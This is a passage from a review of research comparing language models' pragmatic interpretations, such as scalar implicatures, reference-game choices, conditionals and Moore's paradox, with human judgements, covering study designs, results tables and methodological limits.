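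Testing for such a relationship doesn't require the model to get the exact probabilities right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested whether the strength of a model's preference for one answer over another predicted how many people got an everyday reasoning question right, using 42 models with downloadable weights. Human accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in a model's preference. This relationship hardly changed after controlling for the frequency of short word sequences and for GPT-2's surprisal. For the recent model gemma-4-12b-it alone, the increase was 11 points.

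This suggests that item-level scores can carry some information about people, but that is a much weaker claim than the one Franke and colleagues tested, and it concerns a different task. A model can rank questions by difficulty fairly well and still predict badly what share of people will choose each answer.

There is also evidence that people's choices in reference games vary systematically between items. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, describe a picture experiment in which the objects were a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. The target was the green circle. Listeners who heard "green" chose it 64% of the time. Those who heard "circle" chose it only 35% of the time and mostly picked the blue circle, which stood out more. Averaging over the two words gives about 50%, as if people were picking at random between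 the two objects that fit the word. A basic RSA model that treats all objects as equally likely topics would miss this pattern, and so would any test of condition-level averages.

Franke and colleagues mention that people prefer shape words to colour words, and that modellers could add such preferences to RSA. They used the simpler version without them, which passed the test of fit but might have failed with more answers per item.

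### Are listeners reasoning about the speaker?

RSA is also a questionable standard for judging interpretation, because people may not reason the way it describes. Sikos and colleagues point out that reasoning about the speaker could single out the intended object in only about 17% of Frank and Goodman's original items. In their own three experiments, RSA fitted people's choices well, but no better than its literal listener did alone.

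Franke and colleagues improved on the original experiment by using only items where pragmatic reasoning can help, but they did not compare their model with a literal listener, which would choose the target and competitor equally often in their game. The fitted RSA model gives the target about 57% of the choices that are not random guesses, with a credible interval from 52% to 61%. People therefore seem to have favoured the target slightly, but a literal listener with a small bias might fit their choices about as well. The evidence is stronger for production, where people clearly preferred the more informative word.

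Even a clear preference for the target can have other causes. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, had people play a reference game with pictures of creatures wearing hats or scarves, then asked them to explain their choices. Some said they had looked for the creature most similar to the message picture, for instance because its hat faced the same way. Of 38 people who gave this kind of explanation for the easier items, 33 picked the target both times they saw the item. When Mayn and Demberg redesigned the pictures to reduce such biases, the preference for the target shrank somewhat. So human averages, too, can agree with RSA for the wrong reasons. A text version of the game avoids one source of bias, the visual cues.

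The average may also combine quite different people. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* reports that at most around 40% of participants show the pattern expected from more advanced reasoning about the speaker, and that more than a third seem to interpret messages literally. A choice rate of 53% could come from such a mixture or from many people with a slight preference. Franke and colleagues' participants gave only two answers each per condition, which is too few to tell these apart.

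It is also unclear how far results from this one game extend to other kinds of pragmatic inference. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports that logical reasoning ability affects how people play, and describes the game as somewhat puzzle-like. In an earlier study that it cites, performance on a reasoning test did not predict how often people drew scalar implicatures, such as inferring "not all" from "some". These familiar inferences may need less reasoning, and language models have seen far more examples of them than of this kind of game, so the models' scores could fit people better on them.

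### Later work and newer models

Franke and colleagues' paper has no direct follow-up. The research group's publications page lists it only as a 2024 preprint. In their 2026 paper on SAGE, Tsvilodub and colleagues still cite the preprint and say that correct methods for deriving condition-level estimates are crucial. They leave open whether language models can predict differences between people as well as between items. The models Franke and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

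The closest tests with newer models each lack part of the design. Jian and Siddharth compared Llama3-8B-Instruct with RSA on 2,940 text games, each with seven pieces of furniture. The model's ranking of descriptions within a game agreed fairly well with RSA's (rank correlation 0.74), but the correlation between the scores themselves was only 0.30. The model also tended to favour full literal descriptions over shorter informative ones. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 3 made no real difference. The experiment had no human participants, so it compares the model only with a theory whose fit to people is disputed.

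*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) compared models with people on games where a listener has to find a colour patch or a grid of colours from a description. The large Qwen models came close to human performance on the patches, while the LLaVA and Janus models did not do reliably well on either task. But the comparison measures how often the listener finds the right object. A model that always found it would score at least as well as people without showing how people divide their choices between target and competitor.

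*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) comes closer to testing full distributions. It studies "why" questions, where a listener has to work out which alternative the speaker has in mind (why this happened rather than that). For each story, the experiment drew 50 answers from each of four language models and compared their distribution with people's.

A repeat of the reference game could use the same method but would need more human data. With 50 human answers per item, the standard error for an item on which people are evenly split would fall from about 20 percentage points to 7. Covering all 100 items in both conditions would take 10,000 choices, about eight times as many as in the original experiment. At the original rate of £0.45 for four choices, paying participants would cost about £1,125.

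## Agreement and spread across kinds of pragmatic inference

Reference games test only one kind of pragmatic inference, and researchers have compared newer models with people on several others. These comparisons need at least three standards. A model matches people in pattern if whatever raises people's ratings also raises the model's, in degree if the ratings rise by about as much, and in variety if its answers to a question are as spread out as theirs. Many models do well on pattern but badly on degree and variety.

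### Right direction, wrong size

"Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is probably not much of a baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is probably a good one. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour had 108 people rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of the person in 60 sentences of this kind. Llama 3.3 70B rated each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale, at a temperature of 1.

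| | Average rating, "even" | Average rating, "only" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.07 | 4.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 5.00 |

Llama reproduced the pattern, but its ratings for the two words differed by about 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for people. Its ratings also varied much less than people's, and all 2,400 of them for sentences with "only" were 5.

*Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) proposes measuring this kind of exaggeration by dividing the size of an effect in the model by its size in people. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and Llama's ratio here is about 1.6. Mühlenbernd applied the measure to an experiment by Solt and colleagues, in which 371 people each read one of six everyday scenarios. In one scenario, a speaker says that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", either to an insurance agent or to a friend. The participants rated the speaker on six traits,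 such as competence and pedantry, on a seven-point scale. The experiment had ten reliable effects. For example, participants rated precise speakers as more competent, especially when the situation called for precision, as with the insurance agent.

GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reproduced the direction of all ten effects. The table shows how far their ratios were from 1 on average, so lower is better. Mühlenbernd also tried adding instructions based on pragmatic theory.

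| Added instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Consider what else the speaker could have said | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Consider what the speaker might know and want | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Gemini mostly exaggerated, so a value of 1.48 means its effects were around two and a half times as large as people's. Asking for alternatives made the exaggeration worse in two of the three models, although alternatives are central to Grice's account and to RSA. The comparison between the instructions isn't quite fair, because the one about alternatives came with a worked example, unlike the one about knowledge and motives.

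Some of the exaggeration may come from the lack of variety. Suppose that 70% of people rate a precise speaker two points higher than a vague one, and the other 30% rate the two the same. The average effect is 1.4 points. A model that always behaves like the majority shows an effect of 2 points, about 1.4 times the human average, even though most people would agree with each of its ratings.

### One model and many people

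Raising the temperature might seem an easy way to get more varied answers. Brousse and Radpour tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of their sentences, and Llama's ratings hardly changed. The softmax formula shows why. If a model gives two answers the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ at a temperature of 1, their ratio at temperature $T$ is

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/T}$$

If "5" is a million times as probable as "4" at a temperature of 1, it is still a thousand times as probable at a temperature of 2. Higher temperatures also make every other token in the vocabulary more likely. When Kamath and colleagues raised the temperature of reasoning models, the models often produced endless random tokens before their answers became as varied as people's.

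There is a more basic problem with treating repeated samples as if they were participants. The variance of a group's answers to a question has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between people's own averages} + \text{average variance within a person}$$

Sampling one model many times is like asking one person the same question many times, so it captures only the variation within a person. If half of a group would always answer 2 and the other half would always answer 4, all the variation is between people, and asking one of them repeatedly would not reveal it.

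A base model could in principle capture both the agreement and the spread in human judgements, since many people wrote the text it learned from, but post-training pushes it towards the answers of a single assistant.

A model can match the share of people who give each answer without reproducing how consistent each person is from one question to the next. Suppose two-thirds of people always draw an implicature and one-third never do. A model that draws it with probability 2/3 has the right rate for every question. But each person's answers to any two questions always agree, while two independent samples from the model agree only 5/9 of the time.

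People do differ consistently in reference games. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) showed participants pictures of robots and monsters with hats or scarves, along with a message such as a red hat. In the simple trials, the message fits a robot and a green monster, and the speaker has no message for "robot", so a listener can pick the robot by noticing that the speaker had another way to describe the monster. The complex trials resemble the blue-square game, in which the speaker has two true words for each blue object. A listener who imagines the speaker choosing at random between true words cannot tell from "blue" which one is meant. Only a listener who expects the speaker to choose the more informative word will favour the square.

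This gives three types of listener. The literal type picks at random between the objects that fit the message, the second solves only the simple trials, and the third, the RSA listener, solves both. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, the 51 listeners in the analysis chose the target in 77% of simple trials and 57% of complex ones. But within each kind of trial, each individual chose the target either at about chance or at least 75% of the time. The 57% therefore averages people who usually solved the complex trials with people who guessed between two objects, and a model that gave the target a probability of 0.57 would resemble neither group.

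Franke and Degen compared a standard RSA model, in which everyone is the third type, with a model that allows any mixture of the three types. The standard model is a special case of the mixture, so the mixture can always fit the data at least as well. To penalise unnecessary flexibility, they compared how well each model predicted the data before it was fitted. The mixture did better, especially for listeners.

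Some people may choose the distractor on purpose. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* describes participants who picked the only object that the message did not fit, as if the message meant "the odd one out". An analysis that treats every distractor choice as a random error will misdescribe these people.

Researchers can also use separate sources to model differences between people and differences between items. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) does this for atypicality inferences. For example, if a friend mentions that Mary paid for her shopping, you may infer that Mary doesn't always pay. People with higher scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that uses visual patterns, tend to draw more of these inferences. The paper's model uses those scores for differences between people, and human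 ratings and language-model surprisal for differences between items, so the language model doesn't have to reproduce the differences between people.

People's judgements can vary even when they don't fall into distinct types. Kamath and colleagues collected 25 to 30 ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 210 everyday inferences, such as the step from an accident on the highway to worse traffic than usual. The ratings for each item formed a single cluster, although a test on so few ratings could miss a small second group. People agreed closely about outcomes they found very likely or very unlikely and disagreed more about those in between. There was no item that everyone rated near the middle.

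The eight reasoning models agreed with people at the two ends of the scale but rarely gave ratings near the middle. Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than people's on every one of the 210 items. Noise in the human ratings does not explain this difference, because a fresh group of 30 people who rated 30 of the items closely matched the original averages (rank correlation 0.98), with roughly the same spread. Assigning the models personas had little effect, and more reasoning effort did not reliably change any median. Pooling all eight models' answers brought them closer to the original human ratings, but they were still much further away than the second human group's. These inferences depend more on knowledge of the world than on a speaker's intentions, so they are only indirect evidence about pragmatics.

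### One reading for every conditional

"If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" suggests that you will get the money only if you mow the lawn. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", which linguists call a biscuit conditional, does not suggest that the pizza depends on your hunger. In formal logic, each sentence rules out only the case where the first part is true and the second is false, so the first sentence leaves open whether you get the money if you don't mow the lawn.

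Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds on 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary has said Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn is unmown. The question is whether Paul got €50, and "no" counts as the pragmatic answer. In the pizza example, the pragmatic answer is "yes, there is pizza", even though John isn't hungry. The table shows how often people and three of the models gave these answers.

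| | "No money" | "There is pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Most models treated both kinds of conditional the same way. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the logical meaning and so drew neither inference. Eight, including Llama 3.3, read both kinds as "only if", which fits the lawn example but not the pizza example. Falcon tended to answer "yes" to everything.

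Morosi and colleagues treated each model as one participant, and the models' answers didn't vary in the same way as people's. People mostly agreed about the lawn but were divided about the pizza, while the models were divided about the lawn and rarely inferred that there was pizza.

The researchers describe the results as accuracy, which is a poor measure of how closely a model resembles people. A model that always inferred that there was pizza would score 100% but be further from the human rate of 57% than Falcon was. The answer "We can't tell from what Mary said" to the question about Paul also counts as a failure, though it is defensible.

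Models also rate the acceptability of conditionals differently from people. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, used 144 conditionals from an earlier psychological study. In some, the first part supports the second, as in "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off". In others, the first part is irrelevant to the second or counts against it. For example, "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd because the socks are irrelevant, although the TV probably does work.

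On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average ratings were about 69 for supporting conditionals, 25 for irrelevant ones and 24 for those whose if-clause counted against the main clause. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similarly low ratings to the last two groups, but most rated the supporting conditionals lower than people did. Qwen 72B came closest, with 66. The spread again differed, as the models' ratings were bunched at a few values and people's were nearly continuous. The human data are limited, as only three people rated some of the statements.

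A third study, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), looked at presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" takes for granted that Jack has a wetsuit, or perhaps only that he has one if he dives. In the study, 120 people and four models rated how likely such presuppositions were, on a scale from 0 to 7, for 90 sentences. People gave lower ratings when the presupposed thing was rare and when the first part of the sentence was irrelevant to it, as when a sentence says that someone will bring her wetsuit if she likes coffee. The two effects reinforced each other.

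GPT-5 gave both the diver and the coffee drinker a 6. On average, it rated irrelevant sentences higher than relevant ones, so in this case it didn't match even the pattern of people's ratings. The two small open models came closest to people. The table shows results for the version of the task that gave a little background about each person, such as the city they came from. The last column is a score for the models' written explanations, which another language model judged against 59 yes-or-no questions based on linguistic theory.

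| Model | Rank correlation with people | Explanations: checklist questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Not significant | 63% |

The models whose ratings were most like people's therefore gave the worst explanations. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models rely on associations between words. They also point out that larger models may just be better at writing plausible explanations after the fact, and that the checklist may not describe how people think. If the theory behind the checklist is wrong about people, a low score is no evidence against a model. The match with people's ratings was also weak, since a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

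### Right answers without the utterance

A match between answers is also weak evidence if the model would have given the same answer without the speaker's words. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested this with 271 implicatures in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. In one example, someone in a telephone conversation says that some places "really nail them for tax", and the model has to say whether the interpretation "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is true. In a control condition, the researchers removed the speaker's words and asked about the interpretation alone. The table shows how often four models accepted the implicature.

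| Model | "Some", with utterance | "Some", without | Written dialogues, with utterance | Written dialogues, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 100% | 77% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 96% | 67% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 100% | 27% | 98% |

Judging by average ratings, people accepted every "some" implicature. Qwen 2.5 72B did too, but it also accepted them all when it wasn't shown the utterance. Part of the reason must be that "some but not all" is true of most things in the world. The design also favours models biased towards answering "true", since that was the correct answer to every recognition question.

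The RSA listener shows how strong prior beliefs can hide the inference. In the earlier example, hearing "some" raised the probability of "not all" from 50% to 75%, tripling the odds. If the listener is already 95% sure, the same tripling raises the probability only to about 98%, and a listener who ignored the utterance would give almost the same answer. A good test would therefore measure how much the utterance changes the answer, or use cases where prior beliefs point the other way. Nobody asked the human raters about the interpretations without the utterance, so prior beliefs could explain some of their agreement too.

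Implicature cancellation comes closer to such a test. When the speaker follows the remark about tax with "I think they all do that now", the listener should become less confident in "not all". Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted an item as a success if the model first accepted the implicature and then lowered its probability after the cancellation. For people, they used average ratings from five participants per item.

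| | "Some" | News articles | Written dialogues | Natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 91% | 84% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 80% | 81% | 76% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 61% | 66% | 36% |

Models agree well with people on "some" and on short, tidy texts, but poorly on natural conversation. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. During training, human participants had to try again if they gave an unexpected rating, which taught them which ratings the researchers expected. The researchers also measured the GPT models' probabilities more coarsely, estimating them from only ten answers per question. If all ten answers rejected an implicature before the cancellation, the estimate was already zero and could not fall. In natural conversation, GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the implicatures before any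 cancellation, which may be why its probability fell after only 36% of the cancellations.

A model can also respond consistently to an item without responding to the feature that matters. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), seven models played a signalling game in which they picked one option from a fixed menu to convey a hidden pair of objects. Every model's choices depended reliably on the item under all three scoring rules. But in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and rule, a measure of whether the chosen option suited the hidden pair did not distinguish the model from random choice. This is a reason for caution about consistency scores, but Huynh has not yet collected the human data needed to measure agreement with people.

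### Do newer or larger models come closer?

Larger models came closer to people in the Wavelength game, which depends heavily on knowledge about the world. In the studies above, size predicted agreement with people less reliably. On natural conversation, people accepted 78% of implicatures. Llama models' acceptance rose from 10% at 3 billion parameters to 60% at 70 billion, but Gemma 3's fell from 70% at 4 billion to 46% at 27 billion. Qwen 3 4B matched the human figure exactly, while the 32-billion version accepted 48%. Orth and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for large models. Morosi and colleagues found no reliable difference between open and closed models, or between models trained for reasoning and those that were not.

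Reasoning can make a model's judgements less like people's. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept each model's weights fixed and varied only how much it reasoned before answering. One question was whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning reduced how often the model drew the implicature from "some", the one from "or" ("not both"), or both. Qwen3-8B drew the implicature from "some" 39% of the time without reasoning and 1% of the time after full reasoning. In GPT-5, high reasoning effort lowered the rate for "some" by 21 percentage points and the rate for "or" by 19.

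Kou and colleagues also stopped the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. In Qwen3-8B, the implicature rate for "some" rose to 52% after 128 tokens and later fell sharply. People may show the opposite pattern, since in some experiments they drew fewer implicatures under time pressure or when they had to remember something else, though other researchers dispute that these inferences take effort.

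The effect of reasoning depends on the kind of inference. Qwen3-8B got better at figurative language and indirect answers when it reasoned, and it drew slightly more inferences from word pairs such as "good" and "excellent". The effect also differs in some newer models. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4 drew more implicatures from "some", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew more with yes-or-no answers and slightly fewer with three options. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* similarly reports a conflict between methods.

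No people took part in this experiment, so a drop in implicatures doesn't necessarily mean less agreement with people. But Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had human ratings, which favoured the implicature for every "some" item. On those items, reasoning lowered acceptance of the implicature from 89% to 59% in Qwen 3 14B, from 80% to 67% in GPT-5.2 and from 89% to 83% in GPT-5.4. It raised acceptance from 0% to 98% in Qwen 3 0.6B.

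Some of the literalness appears before a model does any reasoning. Kou and colleagues measured several models' answers without reasoning at different stages of training. The base version of OLMo 3 drew the implicature from "some" 76% of the time. The rate was 40% after training on worked examples of reasoning and 32% at the end of training. In Tülu 3, the rate fell from 46% to 14% with preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. But it rose from 41% to 86% in a Qwen 2.5 model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the effect depends on the details of the training. A base model may therefore be a better proxy for people on "some" than the assistant that a developer builds from it. Testing this would require comparing each stage of training with many people's answers to the same sentences.

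## Whether a model's judgements come from reasoning about a speaker

A language model could draw an implicature exactly as often as people do without considering what else the speaker might have said. RSA suggests a way to check this from the model's answers alone. In RSA, the listener's probabilities follow from the speaker's by Bayes' rule. For an utterance $u$ and two states of the world $s_1$ and $s_2$, this means

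$$\frac{L_1(s_1 \mid u)}{L_1(s_2 \mid u)} = \frac{S_1(u \mid s_1)}{S_1(u \mid s_2)} \cdot \frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)}$$

Researchers can therefore ask a model how likely a speaker is to choose each utterance in each state, and separately how likely each state is given the speaker's utterance. If the model interprets utterances by reasoning about that speaker, the two sets of answers should fit the equation.

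In the blue-square game, suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 50% when the speaker means the blue square and 10% when the speaker means the blue circle. If both objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who reasons from these probabilities should favour the square by five to one, or 83%. If the same model, prompted as a listener, gives the square only 55%, its interpretation doesn't match the one its own speaker probabilities imply.

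Prior expectations could still explain that gap, since a listener who thought the circle about four times as likely to be the topic would also end up at 55%. The clearest evidence therefore comes from states in which the speaker would never use the utterance, because a listener reasoning about the speaker would give those states zero probability whatever the prior.

A model that fails this test is not reasoning about the speaker its own answers describe, although it could be reasoning about a different one. Passing does not show that the model is reasoning about a speaker, because any probabilities that obey Bayes' rule will pass, including ones learned directly from many conversations.

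### Who "he" refers to

Psycholinguists have documented differences between how people produce language and how they understand it. When people continue a story that begins "John infuriated Bill", they tend to write about John, who caused the anger. After "John praised Bill", they tend to write about Bill. If the next sentence already begins with "He", their continuations shift towards John in both cases. The usual explanation is that people are more likely to use a pronoun for the subject of the previous sentence, so "He" is a clue that the writer means John.

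Suppose, for illustration, that people would write about John, the subject, 60% of the time, and would use "he" 80% of the time when referring to the subject and 40% when referring to the object. A reader who sees "He" should then give John a probability of 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16), or 75%.

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested four models for this shift in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, using 271 verbs and four kinds of prompt. The shift appeared in six of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. In people, it was 16.8 percentage points after verbs like "infuriate" and 35.2 after verbs like "praise". Only Llama 3.3 70B, answering yes-or-no questions, came close, with shifts of 20.8 and 31 points. The prompt that asked models to continue the story, as the human participants had done, generally produced the least human-like results.

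Lam and colleagues did not measure how often each model would use a pronoun for each character. Their results therefore show whether models share a human pattern, but not whether a model's interpretation of pronouns follows from its own use of them.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining." Both halves can be true at once, since it often rains without a given person knowing. Asserting the sentence is absurd because the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining and then denies that she does. The same words are fine if a teacher asks a pupil to read "It is raining" from a worksheet and the pupil adds "but I don't believe it is raining" as a comment, because the pupil isn't asserting the first half. A listener who considers only the literal meaning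 can't tell these cases apart.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Moore's paradox to run the full speaker-and-listener test. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without reasoning. A speaker called Robin made 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and followed them with "but I don't believe that" (the Moorean sentence), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models had to say whether she made sense.

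Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is the order people produce in a similar task. Haiku with reasoning was the only exception. Rewording the Moorean sentence or inserting other material did not make any model family accept it more often, so the models had not just memorised one exact wording.

The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. When she was reading the statement from a worksheet, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Judged by these answers alone, the models seem to think about the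 speaker.

To find out whether they do, Zheng and colleagues first needed a version of RSA that handles the sentence. The standard speaker says whatever is true and informative. If the gate is closed but Robin has no evidence and no view about it, the Moorean sentence is literally true, so the standard speaker might well say it, although this is Moore's absurd case. Their version replaces truth with permission:

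$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \frac{A(s,u)}{n(u)}$$

Here $A(s,u)$ is 1 if the speaker may say $u$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $n(u)$ is the number of states in which $u$ is literally true, so more specific utterances get more weight. Someone reading aloud may say whatever is on the page. For assertions, philosophers have proposed different norms, such as asserting only what your evidence justifies or only what you believe.

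The two norms give different results when evidence and belief conflict. Suppose inspection reports show that a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin looks down and can't believe it. The evidence norm lets her say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." The belief norm rules this out and lets her say that the skywalk isn't safe.

Zheng and colleagues had the models suggest situations Robin might be in by asking them why she might have said each of four things: that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, and the Moorean sentence. They sorted about 10,500 explanations per utterance into 12 speaker states. Each state specifies whether the gate is closed, what evidence Robin has, what she believes, and whether she is asserting, reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking.

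Each model then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely Robin was to say each of the four utterances in each state. These ratings, rescaled to sum to 1, are the model's "speaker". In separate prompts, the model rated how likely each state was, given what Robin said, and these ratings are its "listener". Models sometimes give a rating of 1 to something impossible, so the researchers measured this noise using two states with obvious answers. They counted an utterance as possible only if its share of the ratings clearly exceeded the noise.

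Most models followed the belief norm as speakers, but their judgements as listeners often did not match their judgements as speakers. Zheng and colleagues counted a false positive when a model, as listener, considered a state possible in which, as speaker, it would not have used the Moorean sentence. Without reasoning, the false positive rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.34 across the four model families. With reasoning, it rose in every family, to between 0.27 and 0.58. The opposite error, rejecting the sentence in a state where the speaker would use it, was less common. Only K2 36B's listener and speaker judgements matched in every state both with and without reasoning. Qwen 4B and K2 7B were the only others whose judgements matched in every state without reasoning.

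Most of the false positives came from states like the skywalk case, in which the statement is true but Robin believes it is false. When asked what Robin would say in such a state, most models answered that she would deny the statement. But when asked what Robin was thinking when she uttered the Moorean sentence, the same models readily suggested that she was in one of these states.

### How far apart are the speaker and the listener?

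The mismatch is real, but it looks smaller without all-or-nothing scoring. The table shows Claude Haiku 5.5's results with reasoning for six of the 12 states. The middle column shows what the RSA listener would conclude from Haiku's own speaker if all 12 states were equally likely beforehand.

| Robin's situation | Speaker uses the Moorean sentence | Listener expected from the speaker | Actual listener |
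|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence and no view | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Saw that it's true, but a feeling makes her disbelieve it | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| Saw that it's true, but disbelieves it anyway | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Reads aloud notes that she knows are wrong | 16% | 21% | 12% |
| Teases a worried friend by pretending to doubt | 18% | 23% | 12% |
| Misspeaks because she is exhausted | 14% | 18% | 9% |

Haiku's listener gives too much weight to a disbelieving Robin and too little to one who is reading or joking. It is still related to the speaker, since the expected and actual listener correlate at about 0.70 across all 12 states. The stricter verdict depends on treating values such as 7% as zero. If those values are really above zero, different priors could explain part of the gap between the expected and actual listener, but Zheng and colleagues did not ask the models how common each state is.

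The study used ratings because token probabilities are unavailable for some models and misleading after a reasoning trace. But these ratings are a model's predictions about Robin, which may differ from what the model would write in her place. No people rated the 12 states, so human ratings might show a similar mismatch. The study is therefore better evidence that RSA describes these models poorly than that the models differ from people.

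Zheng and colleagues used another language model to classify 1,741 traces of the models' written reasoning. When there was no context, the models rejected the sentence in 70% of traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. In the skywalk case, and when Robin was reading her notes aloud, they mostly accepted the sentence by reinterpreting it, for instance as an inner conflict or as a report of what the notes said. In these traces, the models never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

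That conclusion is plausible for a puzzle this famous. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their traces. But as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Also, "sincere assertion implies belief" is a claim about speakers, so a person who explained the oddness that way would be reasoning about Robin, even if only by applying a general rule instead of simulating her choice of words.

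### Choosing words as an RSA speaker would

Even a listener that followed its own speaker perfectly would interpret people badly if that speaker chose words differently from people. In their furniture games, Jian and Siddharth compared the probabilities that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave to whole descriptions with the scores of an RSA speaker. The RSA score for a description $u$ of an object $o$ was

$$S_1(u \mid o) \propto \left(\frac{L_0(o \mid u)}{|u|}\right)^{\alpha}$$

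where $|u|$ is the description's length, so longer descriptions cost more.

The model's ranking agreed fairly well with RSA's, but the agreement seems to come mostly from easy comparisons. Of the 386,510 scored descriptions, 298,200 came from a program that combined features such as size and colour, and many of these were false of the object. The rest were the descriptions to which the model assigned the highest probability. Among these, the rank correlation with RSA ranged only from about −0.25 to 0.50. The model could therefore distinguish false descriptions from true ones, but RSA did little to predict which of several natural descriptions the model would rank higher.

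The model's preference for full, literal descriptions also matters for interpretation. In a room with a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair, "the red one" probably means the desk, because a speaker who meant the chair would have said "the chair". This inference works only if the listener expects speakers to be brief. A listener who expected everyone to say "the small red desk" would have no reason to prefer the desk.

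The results of *On the Same Wavelength?* point to a similar gap. An RSA step did little to improve the networks' guesses but clearly improved their clues. One would expect a network that understood clues by imagining a good clue-giver to give good clues itself. This evidence is only suggestive, since people also understand many expressions they would never think of using.

### A kettle for $10,000

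If Bob says his new kettle cost $10,000, people conclude that it was expensive but cost far less. Kao and colleagues (2014) explained such exaggeration with an extension of RSA that includes the speaker's feelings. The speaker's goal may be to convey the price, the feeling or both. A speaker who only wants to convey annoyance can name any price that would lead a literal listener to infer annoyance, and $10,000 works well. The pragmatic listener weighs each combination of a real price and a feeling by how common the price is, how likely the feeling is at that price, and how likely a speaker with each possible goal would be to choose those words.

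If Bob says his kettle cost $10,000, the best explanation is that he is complaining, because kettles almost never cost that much. The same model explains why "$50" suggests roughly 50 dollars and "$48" suggests exactly 48, a difference that linguists call the pragmatic halo effect.

In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) tested the cognitive model's components separately in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the kettles, watches and laptops from Kao and colleagues' study. The language models' estimates of each price's probability correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, and their estimates of whether a buyer would find a price expensive correlated at 0.78 to 0.97.

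The models interpreted prices too literally and reversed the halo effect by favouring exact readings for round numbers. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini also overestimated how often buyers were conveying that something was too expensive.

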